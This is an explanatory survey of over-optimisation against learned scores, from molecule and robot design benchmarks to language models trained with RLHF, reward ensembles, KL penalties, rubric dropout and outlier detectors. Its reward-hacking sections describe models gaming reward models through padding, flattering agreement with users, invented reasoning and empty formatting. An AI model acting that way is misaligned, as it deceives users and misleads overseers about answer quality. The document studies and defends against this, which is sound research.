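In the LogP task, the search without the critic proposed a molecule with two rings, although only 2.7% of past molecules had two or more. The predictor's typical error was 25.5 on such molecules, compared with 4.6 on the whole dataset. GABO, which uses the critic, proposed a long carbon chain without rings, which had a true score of 22.1. Molecules with two rings are realistic, so here the critic had to detect designs that were rare in the past data rather than impossible ones.

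On the same task, the true scores of all 2,048 candidates had a similar distribution with and without the critic. The critic mainly made good candidates more likely to rank near the top. This helps explain why its advantage shrank with 128 submissions. In that setting, plain Bayesian optimisation reached 135.3 on LogP and GABO reached 122.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

GABO failed most clearly on D'Kitty, where the best of its 128 designs scored 0.72, the same as plain Bayesian optimisation and well below the best past design. GABO reached 0.87 when it started from the best past designs instead of evenly spread ones, and a version that combined the same kind of critic with gradient ascent reached 0.90. The starting points and the optimiser therefore seem to explain much of the failure.

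Yao and colleagues also tested fixed penalties. With one design submitted, the adaptive penalty had an average rank of 1.9 among six versions, and the best fixed value, $\alpha = 0.8$, had 2.4. The adaptive version did much better on LogP and GFP, but worse on TF-Bind-8 and ChEMBL. With gradient ascent, its average rank was only slightly better than that of the best fixed value, 2.3 compared with 2.4. On GFP, the highest single-design score, 3.74, came from $\alpha = 1$, which gives the predictor no weight.

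### Two earlier remedies

Brookes and colleagues called their method conditioning by adaptive sampling, or CbAS. It trains a generative model $p_0(x)$ on past designs and then gradually shifts a copy of it, $q_t(x)$, towards designs with high predicted scores. In each round, it samples designs from $q_t$ and retrains the copy on them with weights

$$w(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{q_t(x)}\,P(S_t \mid x),$$

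where $P(S_t \mid x)$ is the predicted chance that design $x$ exceeds the current target. The target rises as the samples improve. The ratio reduces the weight of designs that the copy produces more often than the original model would, so the search aims at the product in Bayes' rule. In a simulated test, the researchers trained the predictor and $p_0$ on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth of a fluorescence dataset. Methods without a model of past designs found proteins with high predicted and low true fluorescence, while CbAS achieved the highest true fluorescence. They warn that $p_0$ can also mislead the search.

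COM, short for conservative objective models, has no second model. Trabucco and colleagues change the predictor's training instead. At each training step, they start from past designs, follow the predictor's gradient uphill for 50 steps, and lower the predictions for the designs this produces. They also raise the predictions for past designs, so that the gap between the two averages stays below a threshold $\tau$:

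$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[f_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f_\theta(x)] \le \tau.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of designs found by the uphill search and $\mathcal{D}$ is the past data. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions. In COM, $\tau$ was tuned by hand, to 0.5 for all continuous tasks and 2.0 for all discrete ones, but training adjusts the penalty's weight automatically, so Yao and colleagues are only partly right to describe the penalty as tuned by hand. On seven tasks, COM had an average normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.699 for CbAS. COM requires retraining the predictor, whereas CbAS needs only the predictor's outputs, and GABO needs its outputs and gradients.

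### A 2026 comparison with a different ranking

In September 2026, Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five tasks, with 128 submissions and eight runs each. GABO came 21st on average. The scores, on a scale where 1 is the best design in the full benchmark dataset, included:

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best past design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
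| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.812 | 0.896 | 0.382 | 0.802 | 0.628 | 19.4 |
| CbAS | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.421 | 0.921 | 0.630 | 16.7 |
| COM | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| GABO | 0.038 | 0.719 | 0.374 | 0.926 | 0.619 | 21.1 |

The ranking changed because the two papers share only two tasks, D'Kitty and TF-Bind-8, and many of the competing methods were different. GABO's scores on the shared tasks are close to the original 0.72 and 0.954, so the change in ranking does not mean that the 2024 results failed to replicate. GABO did especially badly on Ant, another task of designing a robot's body.

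The table also can't show whether the critic made Bayesian optimisation worse, because Qian and colleagues ran GABO themselves but took the Bayesian optimisation figures from an earlier paper. That paper's implementation scored 0.896 on D'Kitty, while Yao and colleagues' baseline version reached only 0.72, so the two are not equivalent. The top-ranked method, at 3.1, was Qian and colleagues' own. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that GABO's lead in 2024 does not extend to design problems in general.

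### Novelty and reliability

Suppose design A resembles the past data and has a predicted score of 10. Design B is unusual, has a predicted score of 14, and falls 2 points short of the average past design on the critic's scale. The penalised search chooses B if $\lambda$ is below 2 and A if it is above 2. The critic gives B the same score whether B's true score is 13 or 4. If A's true score is 10, choosing A over B lowers the true score by 3 points in the first case and raises it by 6 in the second.

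A critic that keeps designs close to old data therefore also limits how far they can improve. Yao and colleagues warn that too large a $\lambda$ can stop the search from exploring, and Trabucco and colleagues say the same of too strong a penalty in COM. The limit matters most when the past designs are poor. For example, the D'Kitty dataset in the 2024 tests contained only the lowest-scoring 40% of the full collection, so a critic trained on it learned only from the weaker robot designs.

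How much caution is worthwhile depends on how well the data cover the design space. The TF-Bind-8 dataset contains 32,898 of the 65,536 possible eight-letter DNA sequences, about half, so the predictor never has to extrapolate far. In the 2026 comparison, plain gradient ascent scored higher on this task than CbAS, COM and GABO. The Ant task has 60 variables and only 10,004 past designs. Gradient ascent scored 0.273 there, less than half the score of the best past design, while COM reached 0.916.

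The best penalty strength also depends on how many designs someone can test. If they can test only one, an exploit wastes that test. With 128 tests, a weaker penalty may give a better final result, because many of the designs can fail as long as one is very good.

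## Language models that over-optimise a reward model, and the KL penalty

Before any reward optimisation, a language model already assigns a probability to every possible text, and the KL penalty uses that probability as a plausibility constraint. Developers therefore don't need to train a second model to judge plausibility, as a chemist must do with past molecules to judge new ones. The penalty suppresses some exploits, but developers still see language models over-optimise their reward models.

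### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has five steps:

1. Developers pre-train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_0$.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better of two.
3. Developers train a reward model on many such choices, using the comparison formula of Christiano and colleagues.
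4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the reward model's score, usually minus a KL penalty.
5. Some developers then return to step 2, collect comparisons of the new model's answers and retrain the reward model. This resembles the way VICE retrains its classifier on the robot's latest states.

The labels are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

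### What exploits look like in text

Most exploits are ordinary features of good writing taken too far. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists padding, agreement with whatever the user believes, exaggerated politeness, an authoritative tone and heavy formatting. Models also invent plausible reasoning for answers they reached some other way.

For example, if the longer answer was usually the better one in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The language model then writes answers far longer than any in those comparisons, and the extra length no longer makes them better. In the terms used for robots, a padded or flattering answer is a plausible failure, because people often write such text.

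Text can also degenerate into something nobody would write. Korbak and colleagues list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone made the output less fluent, less varied and more repetitive. An inaccurate reward is one cause, but even with a perfect reward, plain reinforcement learning favours producing the single highest-scoring text every time.

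### Measuring over-optimisation in 2022

Tracking true quality during training would require a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

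The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. These curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon errors offset that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero, meaning no net benefit, at twice that distance.

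Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimisers.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher. The coefficients changed smoothly with size, which made the peak predictable. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

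Selection on random error, known as regressional Goodhart, cannot explain the decline in gold score by itself. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart.

These experiments used GPT-3 models. The gold model was a stand-in for people, so its mistakes, and those of the human annotators behind it, count as correct in the results.

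*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish them. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

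### Rubrics and the decline after step 240

Many developers now replace the reward model with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with rubrics, even though explicit criteria look harder to exploit than a single learned score.

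They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. They used GRPO, the same training algorithm as HaWMPO, with 16 answers per question. A cheap model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, they tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from another medical benchmark, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

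Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

A constant difference in leniency could explain a gap between the judges' scores, but not why one score falls while the other rises. The gold judge's errors might still change as the answers change, so Yang and colleagues also read the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. On science questions, every late answer reached the maximum length.

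Their remedy is to remove a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. A tidy summary then earns credit for being "well organised" only when that criterion is on the list. On average, dropping criteria only rescales an answer's lead over the rest of its group, but it also adds noise, mostly for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as a motivation for the method, not as an established explanation.

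The average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, in per cent, were:

| Model size | Medical, all criteria | Medical, 30% dropped | Medical, 50% dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

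Dropping criteria barely changed peak scores, but it slowed the decline that followed without stopping it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 21.5 points after its peak with all the criteria and 16.4 points with half of them dropped. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

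The medical gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with half the criteria dropped, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. One run scored 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. The largest model's gains of 6 to 7 points on science questions are well above the 3.1-point difference between those two runs.

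Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. A second version therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. In the researchers' comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria individually. The 2.8-point gain again depends on the choice of run, because it compares the later run of each version. In the earlier runs, dropping criteria individually scored 1.1 points higher.

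### The KL penalty as a plausibility constraint

Rubric dropout changes the goal score. The KL penalty leaves that score alone and makes unusual text costly. Korbak and colleagues trace its use on generated sequences back to 2017, when researchers called it "conservative fine-tuning", well before the ensembles and outlier detectors that others later tried. Training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right],$$

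where $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A text that becomes a thousand times more common than it was under the reference policy incurs a cost of $\beta \log 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$, each time the policy produces it.

This objective has an exact solution, for which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

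where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Substituting this for $r(x)$ in the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Adding a constant to every reward changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$.

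The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$. The reference policy is $p(x)$, and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ replaces the goal classifier's $p(y \mid x)$. If the reward is the logarithm of a goal classifier's output and $\beta = 1$, the two formulas are identical. Halving $\beta$ to $1/2$ squares the classifier's output, which gives the goal more weight relative to plausibility than Bayes' rule would.

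Unlike a discriminator, a language model gives $\pi_0(x)$ directly and needs no negative examples. But $\pi_0(x)$ measures only how likely the reference policy was to write the text, so a common misconception can have a higher probability than an original insight.

### A rare exploit at three penalty strengths

Suppose that the reference policy answers a question in one of three ways. Ordinary answers have a probability of 90% and a reward of 0. A good answer has a probability of 10% and a reward of 2. A string of nonsense has a probability of one in a billion, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 20. The true values are 0, 2 and 0. The formula for $\pi^*$ then gives:

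| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Nonsense | Average proxy score | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 10% | 0.0000001% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.002% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 42.4% | 34.8% | 22.8% | 5.26 | 0.70 | 4.5 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% | 20.00 | 0.00 | 20.7 |

At $\beta = 2$, the penalty holds the nonsense to about one answer in 50,000. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy writes almost nothing else. True value rises and then collapses as the penalty weakens, while the proxy score only goes up. An exploit $e$ overtakes a good answer $g$ when

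$$r(e) - r(g) > \beta \log\frac{\pi_0(g)}{\pi_0(e)}.$$

Here the nonsense scores 18 points higher and is 100 million times rarer, so it becomes the more likely output once $\beta$ falls below about 0.98. The same condition holds for anything with a reference probability, including classes of robot outcome. A developer cannot use the condition to choose $\beta$ in advance without knowing the score and probability of the worst exploit.

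The penalty is much less useful against a plausible failure. Suppose the reference policy also gives a long, flattering answer 5% of the time, in place of some of the ordinary ones, and the reward model scores it 3. The reference policy gives this answer half as often as the good one, but the optimised policy gives it more often than the good one at any $\beta$ below 1.44. At $\beta = 1.2$, the penalty keeps the nonsense below 2% of answers, but flattering answers are still more common than good ones.

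The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which a real optimiser may never reach. Best-of-n with $n = 1{,}000$ would sample the nonsense for about one prompt in a million. Aouad and colleagues also tested the closed form by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt instead of training a policy, and peak gold scores followed the same pattern as with best-of-n. A sample of that size would almost never contain an exploit this rare.

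In practice, the penalty may have little more effect than stopping training sooner. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the penalty raised the proxy score at any given distance from the reference policy but did not measurably change the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and their algorithm already limits how much the policy changes at each step. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concludes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence.

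### When the errors have heavy tails

In the example, a large enough $\beta$ kept the exploit rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) proved that for some kinds of error, no KL limit, however tight, is enough. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error.

The condition concerns how quickly extreme rewards become rare. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores above $t$. The distribution is *heavy-tailed* if

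$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

which means that $\bar F(t)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal distributions are light-tailed. Power laws, in which $\bar F(t)$ falls like $1/t^3$ for instance, are heavy-tailed.

If the reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs them:

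1. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a target gain $c$.
2. Raise the total probability of all answers that score above $t$ to $c/t$, and lower the rest slightly to compensate. The high-scoring answers contribute at least $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the average reward.
3. The KL cost is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases.

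With $\bar F(t) = 1/t^3$ and a target gain of 10, the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at a threshold of a million. With an exponential tail, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, it is about 10 nats at either threshold. Under a heavy tail, the policy can therefore reach the target gain with little KL divergence by producing an extreme exploit very occasionally.

A policy that hardly differs from the reference policy can't have a much higher average of a light-tailed quantity. So if the true value $V$ is light-tailed, it stays near its starting level while $U$ grows without limit. The closed form also fails, because its constant $Z$, the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every $\beta$.

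Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

### Whether real reward models meet the condition

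Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's rewards for random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) also looked normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings were, but random strings are a poor substitute for a real reference policy.

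Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to attack language models. The best string they found scored about 1.9 points above the average, and its probability under the Llama model was around $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model, but would raise the average reward by only 0.02. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same KL divergence with $n$ around 1.7 million.

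This evidence suggests light tails, but it comes from two small models, and a stronger search might find higher scores. It also describes the tails of the total reward, whereas the theory depends on the tails of the error. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual, though possible, for a light-tailed reward to contain a heavy-tailed error. A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, although very good outcomes above the cap would then score the same even if some were better than others.

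Light tails do not prevent ordinary over-optimisation either. Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell because the errors were not independent of the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but occur only in mediocre answers, whose true value is between −1 and 1. Selecting for extreme proxy scores then picks mediocre answers with large errors, so the average true value never exceeds 1. Over-optimisation has also occurred in practice with rubric scores, which cannot have a heavy tail because they cannot exceed 100%. Yang and colleagues' largest model lost 21.5 points on science questions.

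## Second learned checks on language-model rewards

Since 2023, researchers have tried several learned checks besides the KL penalty: extra reward models, critics that detect unfamiliar text, and methods that correct the reward model's errors while the policy trains. Most of their experiments use a large "gold" reward model instead of human judges, as Gao and colleagues did.

### Several reward models at once

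Two reward models trained on the same comparisons make partly different mistakes, because chance affects training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether combining several models would expose those mistakes. They trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. If $R_i$ is model $i$'s score for an answer, they combined the $k$ scores in three ways:

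$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

Suppose three models each give a good answer 5 points, while an exploit gets 9, 8 and 1 because two of the models overrate it. The exploit has the higher mean score, 6 compared with 5. Its worst-case score is 1, and its uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is about −0.3, so the good answer ranks higher under both of those formulas. But if all three models wrongly give the exploit 9, it ranks higher under all three formulas.

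The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models in the main tests had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In one version, Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human annotators disagree at about that rate. With best-of-n selection and $n$ up to 12,500, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model, though this percentage depends on the zero point of the gold model's scale.

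In reinforcement learning, the policy trained directly against the combined score while the five models stayed fixed. The two conservative formulas reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it until a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was added, which did not noticeably reduce performance. Stopping it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

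Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. A policy can still exploit a misleading feature when all the ensemble's members agree on it, according to the summary of that work by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Coste and colleagues' five models started from the same pre-trained network and learned from the same comparisons, including the wrong labels. If those comparisons favour long answers, all five models will probably learn to favour them too.

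*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute an ensemble needs by giving one network three scoring layers. This network reached gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. Since the layers share almost the whole network, this suggests that training the reward models separately may not have made their errors much more independent.

In a later test, an ensemble did worse than a single reward model. Ono and colleagues used three reward models and an uncertainty penalty to train a policy with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The gold model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones only 6.1% of the time, compared with 21.0% for a single reward model and 15.7% before reinforcement learning. Larger reward models in the ensemble did not improve the result. One summary consisted largely of the word "help". If all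 three reward models overrated such text, their scores would have differed little and the penalty would have been small.

### Penalising tokens outside the training data

Another kind of check estimates whether the policy's text resembles the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, first tested whether the reward model is more accurate on familiar text. They called an answer "supported" if each of its tokens could have followed the preceding text in the reward model's training data. They then paired answers from reinforcement learning with answers from the starting policy. The reward model and the gold model scored the same answer higher in 75.9% of supported pairs but only 58.1% of unsupported ones, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

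Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), uses a reward network with two outputs. One is the usual reward, and the other is $\beta(a \mid s)$, the probability that token $a$ follows text $s$ in the reward model's training data. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The training loss adds the errors of the two outputs together. During reinforcement learning, the network stays fixed and changes the *value function* $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from adding a token:

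$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > 0, \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after the new token and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. Unsupported tokens get this value, so the policy learns to avoid them. Once it does, supported tokens have the same values as in ordinary training. A language model gives every token some positive probability, so in practice the condition needs a cut-off. Ono and colleagues tried cut-offs between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ in their own implementation.

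Like the realism threshold in the placement planner, BSPO rules out some candidates and leaves the scores of the rest unchanged, whereas the KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy. But BSPO tests one token at a time. With a cut-off of $10^{-4}$, it would accept a 50-token answer in which every token has a probability of $10^{-3}$, even though the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-150}$. If tokens in ordinary text typically had a probability of 0.1, an ordinary answer of the same length would have a probability of $10^{-50}$.

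Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes and scored it with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With BSPO, the gold score rose throughout training at all three sizes and ended higher than with the KL penalty or either of two kinds of four-model ensemble. Most of these alternatives over-optimised. The number of unsupported tokens also stayed low under BSPO, but this is weaker evidence because BSPO trains the policy to avoid them.

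The method assumes that the reward model is right about familiar text. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help if the reward model learned the wrong preferences, so padded or flattering answers like those in the training data would still earn high rewards. They also point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no familiar answers.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

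*InfoRM* (2024) changed what the reward model keeps from each answer. It compresses an answer $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$ that should predict the human choice $y$ and contain little else. The usual objective for such an *information bottleneck* is to maximise

$$I(z; y) - \beta\, I(z; x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ here sets the amount of compression. The aim is to remove features that have nothing to do with quality, such as length. However, if annotators did tend to choose longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, and the bottleneck has a reason to keep it.

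The 2024 paper also introduced an indicator of over-optimisation based on $z$. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed the idea into a plausibility critic. They found that exploits tend to lie far from the reference policy's answers in this compressed space. They measure how far with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu),$$

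where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $z$ for answers from the reference policy. The distance takes into account how much each component normally varies. Suppose $z$ has two independent components with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that is 1 unit from the mean in the first component has $D^2 = 1$, and one that is 1 unit away in the second has $D^2 = 100$.

If $z$ is normally distributed, we can calculate the chance that an ordinary answer would lie at least this far out. Miao and colleagues flag an answer as an exploit if that chance is below a limit such as 1%. In the example, this limit corresponds to $D^2 = 9.2$, so only the second answer is flagged. They measure how severe the exploitation is by the share of answers flagged. This share should be about 1% for the reference policy, and a rise during training is a signal to stop or change the settings.

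They also use the distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning. This is the closest counterpart in text to the scene discriminator, but it needs only answers from the reference policy and no fake examples. The reward model and the reference distribution are fixed before reinforcement learning begins.

Using the distance both as a penalty and as a warning is risky. A policy trained to keep the distance small will produce few flagged answers, whether or not it has stopped exploiting the reward model. The critic also uses only the compressed representation, so it cannot detect anything unusual in the information that the bottleneck has discarded.

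Miao and colleagues tested the outlier pattern on four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify the exploits. They also used GPT-4 to compare the final answers. Policies trained on the compressed reward model did better in these comparisons than those trained on a standard one, and the distance penalty improved the results further. The evidence for both the detector and the training method therefore depends on GPT-4's judgements.

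### Reward models held to thresholds

Developers often have several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Adding their scores has the same weakness as the placement planner's weighted sum, so constrained training sets a limit for each score instead.

In the version that *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes, the policy maximises a main reward $R_0$ while each secondary reward $R_j$ must reach a minimum $b_j$. The usual way to enforce such limits is with *Lagrange multipliers*, weights that adjust themselves during training. The policy maximises

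$$\mathbb{E}[R_0] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \sum_j \lambda_j \big(\mathbb{E}[R_j] - b_j\big),$$

and after each step the multiplier changes to

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_j + \eta\,(b_j - \mathbb{E}[R_j])\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the safety score is too low, its weight grows until the policy attends to it. Once the score is above the minimum, the weight shrinks, possibly to zero.

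A plausibility critic could serve as one of the secondary rewards. However, this form sets a minimum for the critic's *average* score, while the placement planner applied its threshold to every candidate. If the minimum average is 0.9, a policy can meet it by scoring 1 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the tenth.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) set maximums instead. Dai and colleagues say this method builds on early stopping. Moskovitz and colleagues first run experiments to find the point at which a higher score from each reward model stops being useful. They then train the policy not to pass that point while minimising its KL divergence from the reference policy. The multipliers work the same way, with the signs reversed. The method requires some measurement of the true outcome in advance, because the proxy score alone is not enough to determine where to set the maximums.

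Dai and colleagues later tested a version of this method with a single fixed reward model. The constraint kept the proxy score near its maximum as intended, but the gold score continued to change. Many policies have the same average proxy score, and training can move between them, so limiting that score does not keep the quality of the answers constant. They also found that the multipliers made training unstable.

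### Retraining on reweighted comparisons

The remaining methods try to limit the first reward model's errors rather than add a separate critic. Reward models usually learn from answers that the reference policy wrote, so they become less accurate as the optimised policy changes. New human comparisons would help but are expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $\pi_i$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ the one that wrote the answers, the weight of a comparison between a preferred answer $a_w$ and a rejected answer $a_l$ is

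$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)}.$$

With enough data, retraining with these weights gives the best available reward model for the current policy's answers. The method alternates between training the policy on 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model.

In the main tests, an 8-billion-parameter gold model compared the policy's answers with reference answers. On Reddit summaries, three rounds of this method raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter policy and from 64.9% to 79.8% for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. The gains on chatbot questions were about 3 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

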